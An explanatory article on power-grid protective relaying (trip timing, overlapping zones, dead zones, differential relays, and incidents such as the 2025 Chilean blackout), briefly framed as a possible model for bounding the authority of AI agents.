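# Protection zones and relay coordination in power grids, and whether AI authority could be bounded the same way

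## What a protective relay does, and why it does not wait for an operator

An electric power grid carries energy from generators to customers through lines, transformers and busbars (the heavy conductors where several circuits meet inside a substation). Any of these can suffer a fault, which is a short circuit or similar failure that lets current flow where it should not, as when a branch falls across a line. A protective relay measures current or voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt fault current. Engineers use the word "trip" for both the relay's signal and the opening of the breaker in response.

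No utility can prevent every fault. In *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, the opening chapter of a 1956 textbook that GE Vernova still distributes, C. Russell Mason argued that past a certain point it is more economical to let some failures happen and limit their effects than to spend more on prevention. Relays do much of this limiting, and they act without waiting for an operator's approval. They are therefore an existing example of machines with standing permission to act on critical equipment, and a possible model for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools.

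### From short circuit to open breaker

Suppose a branch shorts a transmission line on a 60 Hz grid, where the current completes one cycle about every 17 milliseconds. The current surges at once and is far too large to feed into a measuring device, so a current transformer, a sensor on the line, gives the relay a scaled-down copy. A voltage transformer does the same for voltage. The relay compares these measurements with settings engineers chose beforehand. Some relays can identify a fault from the size of the current alone. Others use the current's direction, its timing relative to the voltage, or the ratio of voltage to current.

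This takes a little time even for a fast relay, because the first milliseconds of a fault distort the waveforms it measures. The faster a relay decides, the less certain its decision, which *Power System Relaying* (Horowitz, Phadke and Niemira, 2014) describes as one of the most basic properties of protection.

Once the measurement meets the set condition, the relay closes a contact. In the circuit described in Schneider Electric's *Fundamentals of Protection Practice*, current then flows from a battery through the contact to the breaker's trip coil, an electromagnet that releases the mechanism holding the breaker shut. The coil may need up to 50 watts on a small distribution breaker and 3,000 watts on a large extra-high-voltage one. Older installations often have a sturdier interposing relay between the protective relay and the coil, because the protective relay's own contacts could not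 carry so much current.

The breaker then pulls its contacts apart, but the fault current keeps flowing across the gap as an arc. Alternating current passes through zero twice in every cycle, and the breaker normally puts out the arc at one of those moments. Engineers name breakers by the number of cycles they need to interrupt a current. Kasztenny and Rostron (2018), in *Circuit Breaker Ratings*, give typical times for each step, shown below for 60 Hz.

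| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Relay detects the fault and issues the trip | about 17 ms; 2 to 5 ms for the newest line relays |
| Interposing relay operates, where there is one | 2 to 6 ms |
| Breaker contacts begin to part | 13 ms (two-cycle breaker), 30 ms (three-cycle), 63 ms (five-cycle) |
| Arc burns until the current passes through zero | 8 to 12.5 ms |

With an ordinary relay and a three-cycle breaker, the whole sequence takes about 55 to 65 milliseconds. Current usually reaches a fault on a transmission line from both ends, so a second relay and breaker at the far end go through the same steps.

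### Why nobody approves the trip

A person needs more than sixty milliseconds to notice that a warning light has come on, and approving a relay's action would take seconds. The case for letting the relay act without approval therefore depends on what a fault does in those seconds.

It does damage, to begin with. A fault arc can burn through copper conductors or weld together the laminations of a transformer core within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, according to Schneider Electric, and heavy fault current can harm equipment well away from the arc if it lasts more than a few seconds. The energy that a fault releases is proportional to the square of the current multiplied by the duration:

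energy ∝ I² × t

At ten times the normal current, heat builds up a hundred times as fast. If an operator took six seconds to read an alarm, judge it and press a button, the fault would release a hundred times as much energy as it does in 60 milliseconds.

The larger danger is to the rest of the grid. Conventional generators on a grid turn in step (in synchronism). A nearby short circuit lowers the voltage, so a generator cannot send out its power. Its turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up and gains on the others. If the fault lasts too long, the rotor can no longer settle back into step. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) gives the standard measure of this limit, the critical clearing time, which is the longest a given fault can last with the system still able to return to stable operation. If several generators fall out of step, they can black out a whole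 region.

The time available to clear a fault varies a great deal. GE Power Management's *Consideration of Speed, Dependability, and Security in Pilot Relaying Schemes*, by the engineers Joseph Andrichak and Stanley Wilkinson, compares faults on a pair of parallel lines. A short circuit across all three phases at the end of one line is the worst, because no power can cross either line while it lasts. A fault from a single phase to ground is the mildest. On a long line it may not threaten stability, and more power may cross during the fault than after the faulty line is out of service. Local distribution circuits also tolerate slower clearing. Some trips are therefore less urgent, but the relay has to be ready for the severe faults, which leave no time for an operator to act.

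Some newer equipment leaves even less time to clear a fault. *Critical Clearing Time Enhancement of Droop-Controlled Grid-Forming Inverters with Adaptive Function-Based Parameters* (2026) simulates an inverter, the power electronics through which a battery or solar plant feeds the grid. The inverter recovered from an 18-millisecond fault but lost synchronism after a 20-millisecond one. Both times are well below the 55 milliseconds that an ordinary relay and breaker need, although they come from a single inverter with a solid three-phase short circuit at its own connection point and can't be applied to grids in general.

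Utilities have also come to rely on fast relays to get more capacity from their lines. Mason pointed out that faster relays let an existing line carry more load without loss of synchronism, and that a utility could weigh their cost against that of building another line. A grid that loads its lines on the assumption of fast tripping would have to carry less power if it added an approval step.

People still have a role in protection. Mason described relays and station operators as sometimes in competition, and divided the work between them by how fast the trouble develops. If an abnormal condition builds slowly enough to be corrected before it does harm, the relay should only sound an alarm, because an alert operator may save an important machine from disconnection. If the equipment needs quick and accurate action, Mason thought it unwise to rely on an operator, who would have other things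 to do once trouble started. Some utilities, embarrassed by wrong relay trips, preferred operators anyway, an attitude Mason found understandable but said "cannot be supported logically". Nearly sixty years later, Horowitz and colleagues treat the question as settled, because protection often has to respond within a few milliseconds, which makes human intervention impossible.

### What makes a relay good

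Mason judged relays by sensitivity, selectivity and speed. A relay is sensitive enough if it operates for the faintest fault it is supposed to catch. It is selective if it opens only the breakers needed to isolate the fault, so that as few customers as possible lose power. Speed is the time from the start of the fault to the trip, and Mason called it the "pay-off" that sensitivity and selectivity make worth having.

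Faster tripping has drawbacks. Andrichak and Wilkinson explain that designers can make an electronic relay very fast by letting it respond to briefer signals, but it then also responds to harmless electrical disturbances from switching and distant faults. Opening sooner also makes the current slightly harder for the breaker to interrupt, because fault current is often lopsided at first. Kasztenny and Rostron calculate that a relay tripping in 3 milliseconds reduces a three-cycle breaker's interrupting rating by about 3.5 percent, which the usual safety margins cover.

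Reliability needs a more careful definition for relays than for most machines, because a relay can fail in two opposite ways. It can stay still when it should trip, or trip when it should stay still. Engineers therefore split reliability in two. Dependability is the likelihood that a relay trips when it should. Security is the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. (The word has nothing to do here with hackers or intruders.)

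Adding a second, identical relay can improve either dependability or security, depending on how the pair is wired, but it worsens the other. Suppose each relay independently misses one in a hundred faults on its own line and trips wrongly for one in a hundred faults elsewhere. If either relay alone can trip the breaker, the pair misses a fault only when both fail, which happens once in 10,000 times, but the rate of unneeded trips rises to almost two in a hundred. If both relays must operate before the breaker opens, unneeded trips fall to one in 10,000, but missed faults rise to almost two in a hundred.

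Utilities use both arrangements. According to Schneider Electric, they have long required two relay systems to agree before disconnecting a busbar, because losing one can black out a wide area, while on important lines they often let either system trip alone. Adding a third relay and requiring any two of the three to agree improves both figures but costs more, and Schneider Electric describes such schemes as rare. The calculations above also assume that the relays fail independently, which is not true if they share a battery or the same wrong setting. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) cites an analysis in which two-out-of-three voting cut the probability of a misoperation (an unneeded trip, or a missed or late one) by a factor of three in transformer protection, but adds that voting does not remove every such error.

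### Which mistake to prefer

When engineers have had to risk either more unneeded trips or more failures to trip, they have traditionally accepted the unneeded trips. Mason called this the best general practice because, in past major shutdowns, failure to trip or excessive delay in tripping had been "by far the worse offender".

Horowitz and colleagues explain that a transmission grid offers many paths from generators to customers, so when a relay removes a healthy line, power flows around the gap. But an uncleared fault keeps burning equipment and pulling generators out of step. Designers have therefore leaned toward dependability, and most relay misoperations are unneeded trips.

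That reasoning holds only while there are other paths. Horowitz and colleagues say that the preference is no longer appropriate on a radial system, where a single route feeds every customer, or on a grid already in an emergency, where the remaining lines may have no spare capacity. PSERC (2002), a university research centre on power systems, criticised the preference more sharply, saying that designers had gained dependability "at the cost of global security" and that hidden failures were the natural result. A hidden failure is a defect in the protection that stays unnoticed until abnormal conditions expose it, so the wrong trip tends to come when the grid is least able to withstand it. Mason's rule still stands, but with qualifications prompted by later blackouts in which relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no fault.

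Utilities do not always weigh the two errors this calmly. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) describes a cycle, familiar to protection engineers, in which a utility changes its settings in response to its most recent error. A relay misses a fault, so the utility makes its settings more sensitive. Years later the same line trips unnecessarily, and the utility is tempted to undo the change. The paper suggests several remedies, including a relay that switches between groups of settings to favour security in some conditions and dependability in others. That would at least meet the objection that no single balance suits a grid in both normal conditions and emergencies.

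Wildfire risk has led PG&E, which supplies much of northern California, to make its lines trip more readily. The company said in June 2022 that its special safety settings cut power within a tenth of a second when, for example, a branch touches a line. PG&E (2025) reported 65 percent fewer ignitions on lines with these settings in the previous year, compared with the average for 2018 to 2020 under similar fire risk. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and other fire-prevention work may account for part of the drop. Paso Robles Daily News, in *PG&E's new safety measure has led to 50-percent decrease in potential ignitions*, reported more frequent and longer outages for some customers, though even many outages seem preferable to a fire that destroys a town.

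### How far a relay's authority goes

A protective relay has authority only to open specific breakers when a measured condition occurs. It cannot raise a generator's output, lower a voltage or reroute power. Horowitz and colleagues assign those tasks to a separate layer of control equipment, which adjusts the grid continuously, whereas protection changes the grid's structure by operating breakers. They concede that computer-based devices have begun to make this distinction less clear, because a single device can perform both functions.

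The wiring enforces much of this limit. A relay can trip only the breakers whose trip coils its contacts can energise, even if its assessment of the fault is badly wrong. In the basic circuit that Schneider Electric describes, a hand switch is wired in parallel with the relay's contacts, so either the operator or the relay can open the breaker alone, but the operator cannot use the switch to block a trip. A relay can have even less authority to restore the circuit. Where engineers want the breaker to stay open after a trip, they can use a relay whose contacts remain in the tripped position until someone resets them.

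People make most of the judgements in advance, when they choose which condition will cause a trip, which breakers will open, and the relay's zone of protection, which is the part of the network where it must respond to faults.

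## How the grid is divided into overlapping zones

Protection engineers divide a grid into elements (generators, transformers, busbars and lines) and give each its own zone of protection. Mason stated the rule that a fault anywhere in a zone trips all the breakers in that zone and no others. This works only if there is a breaker wherever one element connects to the next. A line therefore needs a breaker at each end, a transformer one on each side, and a busbar one for every circuit that meets there. Utilities occasionally leave out the breaker between two neighbouring elements, and a fault in either one then disconnects both.

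A zone has one boundary for detection and another for disconnection. Current transformers set the detection boundary, because relays can locate a fault only from the currents they measure, while breakers set the disconnection boundary. ENTSO-E's *Busbar Protection* (2019), a guide from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes the edges of a busbar zone this way. The two boundaries are often a short distance apart, and relays can fail to isolate a fault between them even when working correctly.

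In the examples below, each relay has current transformers at every edge of its zone, as differential relays do (explained in the next section). Some line relays measure at only one end. Their zones have a definite start, but Schneider Electric notes that the far limit varies with system conditions and measurement errors.

### A network with seven breakers

The small network below takes power from the rest of the grid through breaker 1 and delivers it to a town through breaker 7. Two parallel lines join the busbars, and either can carry the town's whole load.

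```
                          ┌─[2]─ north line ─[3]─┐
grid ─[1]─ west busbar ───┤                      ├─── east busbar ─[6]─ transformer ─[7]─ town
                          └─[4]─ south line ─[5]─┘
```

| Location of the fault | Breakers that open | Elements out of service | Effect on the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| West busbar | 1, 2, 4 | West busbar | Loses power |
| North line | 2, 3 | North line | None; the south line supplies it |
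| South line | 4, 5 | South line | None; the north line supplies it |
| East busbar | 3, 5, 6 | East busbar | Loses power |
| Transformer | 6, 7 | Transformer | Loses power |
| Overlap at breaker 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | North line and east busbar | Loses power |

Breakers 2 to 6 each belong to two zones, so two relays can trip each of them. A fault on either busbar blacks out the town, which is one reason real substations often have more than one busbar. Of the 24 European operators that answered ENTSO-E's survey, 20 use double busbars.

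The list of open breakers also helps to locate a fault afterwards. Mason set his readers an exercise in which they had to work out from the breaker numbers where the short circuit was and whether any equipment had failed. If breakers 2, 3, 5 and 6 have opened here, an engineer would look first at the equipment around breaker 3.

### Why the zones overlap

Breaker 3 has a current transformer on each side. The north line's relay uses the one on the busbar side, and the east busbar's relay uses the one on the line side, so both zones contain the breaker and a short stretch of conductor. A fault there trips both zones. If the fault is on the line side of the breaker, opening breakers 2 and 3 would have been enough, and the town loses power unnecessarily.

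Mason accepted this drawback and called overlap "the lesser of the two evils", because a fault in a gap between the two zones would lie in neither, and no breaker would open. Engineers still work this way. PJM's *Relays* (2025), a training course from the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, identifies overlapping zones as the key point to remember about protection schemes.

Engineers prefer to put the overlap around a breaker because a fault anywhere else then opens the fewest possible breakers. Suppose they put it a little way along the north line instead, with both current transformers on the line side of breaker 3. A fault between the breaker and the overlap would be in the busbar's zone only. Opening breakers 3, 5 and 6 would leave the fault connected to the line, so the busbar relay would have to trip breaker 2 as well. The relay cannot distinguish one point in its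 zone from another, so it would also trip breaker 2 for every fault on the busbar itself. Mason said that utilities often accept this arrangement in metal-clad switchgear, where breakers sit in compact steel cabinets, to save money or space. He thought the application determined whether the extra trips were objectionable.

Keeping the overlap short limits how often one fault disconnects two elements. Mason expected such faults to be rare, and they are, but the overlap contains a breaker and current transformers, which can fail themselves. In November 2023 a current transformer failed at Braemar substation in Queensland, six minutes after its breaker had returned to service following routine oil sampling. According to *Trip of Braemar No. 4 275 kV busbar* (2024), an incident report from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), the failed device was in both the busbar zone and a line zone,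 and the relays tripped nine breakers at two substations. The busbar was out of service for six hours and the line for two days. No customer lost power, but for more than four hours AEMO had to operate the grid on the assumption that a single further event could disconnect all the generating units and the solar farm at Darling Downs.

Other faults where zones overlap have disconnected more equipment. AEMO's *Trip of Tamworth No 3 330 kV Busbar on 20 February 2018* describes how one failed current transformer put a busbar, two lines and two transformers out of service, with the relays operating as designed.

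### The dead zone

Many breakers have a current transformer on one side only. Chang (2015), in *Bus Protection Fundamentals*, a lecture for the equipment maker ABB, relates this to the breaker's design. A dead-tank breaker, whose contacts sit inside an earthed metal tank, has current transformers at both ends. A live-tank breaker, whose contacts sit inside an insulator at line voltage, may have only one, mounted separately beside it. Two zones then meet at that current transformer, with no overlap and no gap in detection. But the breaker is some distance from the transformer, and the stretch between them is a dead zone, where the normal trips do not fully clear a fault.

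Suppose that breaker 3 has a current transformer only on its line side, and a fault occurs between them.

1. The east busbar's zone extends through breaker 3 to the current transformer, so the fault is inside it. The busbar relay trips breakers 3, 5 and 6, and the town loses power.
2. Breaker 3 opens, but the fault is on the line side of it. Current keeps arriving from the west busbar through breaker 2 and the north line.
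3. The line relay compares the current entering the line at breaker 2 with the current passing the far current transformer. The two match, because the fault is beyond both measuring points. The fault is outside the relay's zone, and the relay does not trip.
4. Only breaker 2 can stop the current, and neither relay has tripped it.

ABB's *REB670*, the manual for a busbar relay, describes the reverse case, where the current transformer is on the busbar side. The line relay trips breakers 2 and 3, but the south line keeps feeding the fault through the east busbar. The east busbar's relay does not respond because the fault is outside its zone. All the operators in ENTSO-E's survey put the current transformer on the line side.

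AEMO's *Trip of Strathmore 275 kV No. 2 busbar* (2024) describes a current transformer that failed in Queensland, Australia, in January 2024. The transformer was inside the busbar's zone but outside the zone of the line from Nebo substation. The busbar relay tripped seven breakers, but the line kept feeding the fault. Breaker-failure protection, which is meant for breakers that do not interrupt the current when signalled to open, then tripped the line at Nebo. Clearing the fault took 210 milliseconds, more than three times as long as an ordinary trip, though within the 250 milliseconds that Australian rules allow.

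The fault also seems to have spread inside the damaged device until it crossed into the line's zone. The line relays then responded too, which started an automatic reclosing sequence. About five seconds later, the breaker at Nebo closed onto the fault, and the line tripped again.

The other version occurred at Brinkworth in South Australia in October 2020, when a current transformer on the busbar side of a breaker exploded. AEMO's *Failure of 275 kV Current Transformer at Brinkworth Substation* (2021) reports that the line relays tripped both ends of the line, but a second line and a transformer still fed the fault. Breaker-failure protection cleared it after about 280 milliseconds and left both of the substation's 275 kV busbars dead. The relays worked as intended in both incidents, so the delay came from the position of the current transformers.

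### What the remedies cost

One remedy is intertripping, in which a relay at one end of a line sends a trip signal to the breaker at the other end. In the example, the east busbar's relay would trip breaker 2 whenever it tripped breaker 3. This needs a communication link to the far substation, and it opens breaker 2 even when the fault is elsewhere on the busbar. That would hardly matter in the seven-breaker network, because the north line has nothing to supply once the east busbar is dead, but on a line that also supplies customers along its route, it would cut them off.

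A false signal can also disconnect a healthy line. PJM lists interference and faulty signalling equipment among the causes of unwanted trips in schemes where a remote signal can open a breaker by itself. ENTSO-E describes a more cautious scheme, in which the signal only speeds up the relay at the far end.

Zone extension moves the edge of a zone after a breaker has opened. The busbar relay's logic sets the current from that breaker's current transformer to zero, so the zone ends at the open breaker. If the current transformer is on the busbar side, the busbar's zone extends to cover the dead zone, and the relay trips the remaining breakers on the busbar. The utility needs no link to another substation, but the fault continues until the first breaker and then the remaining ones have opened.

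If the current transformer is on the line side, the same change shrinks the busbar's zone, so other logic has to cover the dead zone. End-fault logic sends a trip signal to the far end of the line if current is still flowing past the current transformer while the breaker is open. It is most useful when the breaker was already open, for instance while a utility energises a line from the other end. A dead-zone fault would otherwise make the busbar relay shut down a healthy busbar without clearing the fault. End-fault logic keeps the busbar in service and trips only the far end, after a delay of typically 40 milliseconds in ABB's description.

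End-fault logic helps less if the breaker was closed when the fault began, because the busbar relay has already tripped. ABB's example also delays the switch to this logic. On cable and transformer circuits, it waits 400 milliseconds after the breaker opens. On overhead lines, it waits until after the longest pause before automatic reclosing. With these delays, a fault like the one at Strathmore would still need breaker-failure protection or an intertrip from the busbar relay.

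End-fault logic and zone extension both depend on correct signals about which switches are open. If a breaker closes before the relay has added that breaker's current transformer back into its calculation, ordinary load current can look like a fault. ENTSO-E therefore recommends signalling the relay before the breaker closes. In related logic, a wrong signal caused trouble at a Czech 400 kV substation in October 2014. A broken rod left one phase of a disconnector (a switch for isolating equipment) open, but the position signal showed all three phases closed. The busbar relay's currents no longer balanced, so its self-monitoring blocked it from tripping. A fault followed seconds later, and relays at the far ends of the lines and transformers had to clear it.

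Placing current transformers on both sides of the breaker removes the dead zone. The second one adds cost and takes up room, and Schneider Electric says this is why many substations do without it. Using both also brings back the overlap, so a fault between the two current transformers disconnects both elements, as it did at Braemar.

The choice is harder at a bus coupler, a breaker that joins two busbars in the same substation. ABB explains that if the coupler has one current transformer, a fault in the dead zone first trips the wrong busbar and stays connected to the other, whose relay does not respond because the fault is outside its zone. If the coupler has two, the simplest scheme trips both busbars at once. According to AEMO's *Trip of Richmond No.2 & No.4 220kV Busbars on 7 June 2016*, relays on both busbars operated this way at Richmond, in Melbourne, when a current transformer beside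 a bus coupler failed and caught fire.

ENTSO-E describes a more selective scheme for couplers with two current transformers. The relay opens only the coupler, waits about 100 milliseconds while it redraws the zones, and then trips the busbar that still has the fault. European operators usually pay for the second current transformer only in gas-insulated substations, or in open-air ones important enough to need fast and selective clearing. The delay avoids tripping a second busbar, but it is safe only where the critical clearing time allows an extra tenth of a second.

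## Differential relays, which compare current at every edge of a zone

Unit protection measures at every edge of its zone and does not respond to faults outside it. Non-unit protection measures at one point, so the far limit of its zone, known as the relay's reach, is an estimate. A non-unit relay may therefore respond to a fault in a neighbouring zone, and engineers often delay it so that the neighbouring relay can clear the fault first. Unit relays don't need this delay. According to Schneider Electric, unit protection is normal practice on generators and extra-high-voltage equipment, which need the fastest clearing, while distribution circuits usually have relays with time delays.

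The differential relay, the main form of unit protection, compares the currents entering and leaving its zone. Thompson (2010), in *Percentage Restrained Differential, Percentage of What?*, ranks the differential method as the most selective of the common methods of detecting faults.

### Current in and current out

Under Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into any point of a circuit add up to zero, if currents flowing out count as negative. The same is true of a healthy line or busbar. If 5 A enters a busbar on one circuit, and 4 A and 1 A leave on two others, the sum is zero. When a short circuit occurs inside the zone, some current leaves through the fault, where no current transformer measures it, so the measured currents no longer add up to zero.

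Load current, however heavy, does not change the sum because it leaves the zone again, and the same is true of current passing through the zone to a fault elsewhere. Engineers can therefore set a differential relay to respond to fault currents smaller than the normal load, which they cannot do with a relay that measures only the size of the current.

In practice the current transformers never agree exactly, and their errors grow with the current. A fixed threshold high enough to tolerate the worst error would miss small faults. Most differential relays for power transformers instead use percentage restraint, which raises the threshold as more current passes through the zone. For a zone with two edges:

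operating current = |I₁ + I₂|

restraint current = (|I₁| + |I₂|) ÷ 2

trip if operating current > slope × restraint current

The operating current is the size of the difference between the current entering the zone and the current leaving it. The restraint current, here the average of the two measurements, indicates how much current is passing through. The slope is a percentage that an engineer chooses. The relay also has a minimum operating current, so that small errors at light load do not trip it.

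The table applies a 25 percent slope to the north line in the seven-breaker network, with current transformers at breakers 2 and 3. It assumes the two currents rise and fall exactly together.

| Fault | Reading at breaker 2 | Reading at breaker 3 | Operating current | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the north line | 5,000 A in | 3,000 A in | 8,000 A | 1,000 A | Trips correctly |
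| Outside, both readings accurate | 10,000 A in | 10,000 A out | 0 A | 2,500 A | Holds |
| Outside, breaker 3 reads 20% low | 10,000 A in | 8,000 A out | 2,000 A | 2,250 A | Holds |
| Outside, breaker 3 reads 30% low | 10,000 A in | 7,000 A out | 3,000 A | 2,125 A | Trips wrongly |

For the fault on the line, both currents flow inward, so the operating current is 200 percent of their average, whatever each end contributes. With a 25 percent slope, that is eight times the threshold. The margin is much smaller for outside faults, because a low reading at one end both increases the operating current and reduces the restraint. At the same slope, the relay trips wrongly once one reading is more than about 22 percent low.

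If the outside fault is on the south line, that line trips correctly, but the north line wrongly trips too, and the town loses power.

The effect of a 25 percent slope depends on how the relay calculates restraint. Some relays use the sum of the currents, so a 25 percent setting on them is equivalent to 50 percent here. In the last row of the table, their threshold would be 4,250 A and they would not trip. Other relays use the largest single current, so their threshold would be 2,500 A and they would trip wrongly. An engineer who copies a percentage from one make of relay to another can therefore double or halve the error that the protection tolerates.

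### How much error to allow

A power transformer complicates the comparison because its currents differ even when it has no fault. It draws a small current to magnetise its core, and its tap changers alter the ratio between its two sides. In one example, Thompson adds 4 percent for magnetising current, 15 percent for two kinds of tap changer, 3 percent for the current transformers and 5 percent for the relay's own measurement. The total is 27 percent, which requires a slope of at least 32 percent with average restraint, so the 25 percent slope in the table would be too low. If the engineer knows the position of the manual tap changer and the current transformers are lightly loaded, the total falls to 20 percent, and a 25 percent slope is just enough.

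A higher slope makes the relay less sensitive, so it can miss faults that begin between a few turns of a winding. If 5 percent of the winding shorts, the current at the transformer's terminals is only a twentieth of the current in the damaged turns, and the load current continues to add restraint. Suppose 1,150 A enters and 1,000 A leaves. The difference of 150 A is below the 25 percent threshold of 269 A, so the relay does not trip while the damage spreads to more turns. Some relays also compare the imbalance among the three phases. Ordinary load adds almost nothing to that measurement, so these relays can detect much smaller winding faults.

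### When a current transformer saturates

The 30 percent error in the table is far outside a current transformer's normal accuracy. Errors that large come from saturation. Changing magnetic flux in the transformer's iron core drives the current that goes to the relay, but the core can hold only so much flux. Once it reaches that limit, the flux stops changing and the current to the relay drops towards zero, even though the current being measured is as large as before.

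Very large currents can saturate a current transformer's core, and lopsided currents do so more easily. Fault current is often lopsided at first, so each cycle pushes the flux further in one direction than the other, and the flux builds up. The transformer recovers as the current evens out.

American standards require current transformers for relays to be accurate within 10 percent at 20 times their rated current. That test uses a symmetrical current, so Thompson warns against adding just 10 percent to the slope to allow for saturation. Only a detailed simulation gives the error with any precision. For a rough setting, Thompson assumes that the worst current transformer delivers half the current it should. With average restraint, the operating current is then 67 percent of the restraint for a fault outside the zone and 200 percent for one inside, so the slope can be set well clear of both.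 With the largest current as restraint, the slope has to fall between 83 and 100 percent in Thompson's three-circuit example. If two circuits contribute equally to a fault on the third, no slope can separate outside faults from inside ones.

Utilities can reduce saturation by using better current transformers, a higher ratio between the real current and the copy, or wiring with less resistance to the relay, according to *Fundamentals of Modern Protective Relaying*, a course by GE engineers Smith and Wester. With a higher ratio, however, small faults produce a signal too weak to measure. In Thompson's example, changing the ratio from 1200:5 to 2000:5 raises the smallest detectable fault from 29 to 48 percent of the power transformer's rated current.

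The relay can also require a larger difference before it trips when saturation is likely. A dual-slope relay has a low slope for small currents and a steeper one for large currents. GE's *T60 Percent Differential Calculations* recommends 98 percent for the steeper slope of one transformer relay, to keep the relay stable if a current transformer partly saturates during an outside fault. That relay uses the largest current as restraint, so a fault fed from only one side produces a ratio of exactly 100 percent.

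An adaptive relay keeps the low slope until it detects an outside fault, then switches to the steeper slope until the fault is over. A core takes time to saturate, so at the start of an outside fault the restraint current jumps while the operating current stays near zero. An inside fault makes both rise together. With a second slope of 70 percent, the relay in the table would not trip even if breaker 3 read 50 percent low (5,000 A of operating current against a threshold of 5,250 A). It could still trip if the fault spread into its zone, though with less sensitivity.

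Sometimes it is better to make a zone smaller than to use a more sophisticated relay. In Thompson's example, one relay covers a power transformer and the conductors that join it to two incoming lines. A fault on one of those lines can draw nearly 50 times the transformer's rated current across the conductors, so protecting them requires a high slope, but protecting the transformer requires a low one. Thompson recommends separate relays for the transformer and the conductors, which adds minimal cost compared with the price of the transformer.

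Saturation can also prevent a correct trip. When a utility energises a power transformer, a large magnetising current flows in but not out. Relays detect this harmless surge by its second harmonic, a component at twice the grid's frequency, and block the trip. But a saturated current transformer distorts the waveform and can produce the same harmonic during a real fault inside the power transformer. *Enhanced transformer differential protection design test and field experience* (2021) describes relays that examine the waveform's shape and remove the block when the distortion comes from saturation.

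### Comparing the two ends of a line

A relay for a busbar or power transformer is usually wired to every current transformer in its zone. The ends of a transmission line can be hundreds of miles apart, so each end has its own relay and the two exchange measurements over a communication channel. Kasztenny, Benmouyal and colleagues (2011), in *Tutorial on Operating Characteristics of Microprocessor-Based Multiterminal Line Current Differential Relays*, explain that many of these channels began as telephone circuits carrying 64 kilobits per second. That allows about 260 bits in a quarter of a cycle, including addresses and error checks. With so little data from the far end, a line relay has more trouble than a busbar relay detecting an outside fault before a current transformer saturates.

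The relays must also compare currents measured at the same instant. In the usual method, called ping-pong, one relay sends a message, the other replies, and the first takes half the round-trip time as the delay in each direction. This works only if the two delays are equal. If a message takes 2 milliseconds longer in one direction than in the other, the estimate is wrong by 1 millisecond, or about 22 degrees of a 60 Hz cycle. A steady load of 1,000 A would then appear to produce a difference of about 375 A. At that load, a relay with a plain 25 percent slope trips at 250 A, so it would take the line out of service even though there was no fault.

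Practical line relays tolerate more misalignment than this but are less sensitive as a result. Satellite clocks at both ends would remove the need to estimate the delay, but Kasztenny and colleagues say that relying on GPS for protection is not commonly accepted. Relays can also compare only the imbalance among the phases, which is small in normal operation, so a timing error creates little false difference. But a saturated current transformer can create a false imbalance during an outside fault, when there may be no real imbalance to restrain the relay.

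Channel faults can cause worse problems than timing errors. If a communications engineer accidentally loops a channel back on itself, each relay receives its own measurement and adds it to itself. The operating current is then 200 percent of the restraint, as it would be for a fault on the line. Relays include an address in each message so that they can reject their own data. If the channel fails completely, the relay has no remote measurement to compare with its own and must suspend its differential function. The line then depends on another channel or another kind of relay.

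Restoring a failed channel can be dangerous too. On 25 February 2025, relays disconnected both circuits of a 500 kV line in northern Chile that was carrying about 1,800 MW southward. Interchile, the line's owner, had reported at 1:35 p.m. that the main communications module had failed and the backup was fully operational, according to AméricaEconomía. The differential function was inactive in one of the line's two sets of relays, while the other set kept working over the backup channel.

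About 100 minutes later, during an attempt to restore the main channel, the inactive function resynchronised and tripped the line. The grid operator's fault study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), found no fault on the line or any other primary equipment. The entire national grid went down, losing about 11,000 MW of demand.

Interchile told the operator that it did not yet know why the function had tripped. By October, a manager at the grid operator had attributed the trip to a manual attempt to resynchronise the module, in the presentation *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025). The operator has since told owners to replace failed modules and make the communication channels independent and redundant. Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) simulated the event in *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout* and concluded that the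 grid could probably have avoided total collapse if generators and emergency schemes had behaved as the rules required.

The second set of relays could not prevent this error from tripping the line, because one set was enough to open the breakers. The module's failure did no harm while the differential function was inactive, but the line tripped when the function resumed, still able to open the breakers. Blocking its trip signals until the measurements from both ends agreed would probably have kept the line in service.

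### The price of a firm boundary

A differential relay can trip without deliberate delay because any fault it detects should be in its own zone. It also needs little information about the rest of the grid. In *Protection fundamentals*, a university lecture, Aristidou (2022) notes that engineers can set one without calculating the grid's fault currents. The setting therefore remains usable when new lines or power plants change those currents, though the current transformers must still handle the largest of them.

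But the relay depends on every current transformer at the edge of its zone. Suppose the north line is carrying 1,000 A and the signal from breaker 3 is lost. The relay measures 1,000 A in and nothing out. The operating current is 1,000 A and the average is 500 A, so the ratio is 200 percent, the same as in a real fault. No slope suitable for detecting faults can prevent this trip. The relay needs a separate check, such as a minimum operating current above the normal load or self-monitoring that blocks the relay when the currents stop balancing. The minimum current makes the relay miss small faults. The Czech busbar relay had self-monitoring and was blocked when a real fault occurred. Larger zones have more current transformers whose signals can be lost. A line with three ends and two breakers at each end has six per phase.

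A differential relay also provides no backup for neighbouring zones. If a fault occurs on the east busbar and the busbar's relay fails, heavy current flows through the north line towards the fault. The line's relay measures the same current at both ends, so it does not trip while the fault lasts. Schneider Electric therefore describes adding overcurrent relays to a line that already has differential protection. These also respond to faults beyond the line, so they need a time delay to let relays closer to the fault act first.

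## Time grading, which decides which relay trips first

An overcurrent relay trips when the current through it stays above a chosen setting for long enough. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays*, a chapter by Mason, calls this the simplest and cheapest way to protect a line, but also the most difficult to apply. The difficulty is coordination, which means choosing settings so that relays trip in the intended order.

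Take a radial circuit with three relays in series:

```
source ──[A]────────[B]────────[C]──────── fault
```

The same fault current flows through all three relays, so engineers give each one a longer delay than the next relay downstream (further from the source). This is called time grading.

1. The current exceeds all three settings, and all three relays start timing.
2. Relay C has the shortest delay. It trips, and its breaker interrupts the current.
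3. The current through A and B falls back to the load of the customers still connected, and both relays reset without tripping.
4. If C or its breaker fails, the current continues, and B trips when its own delay ends.

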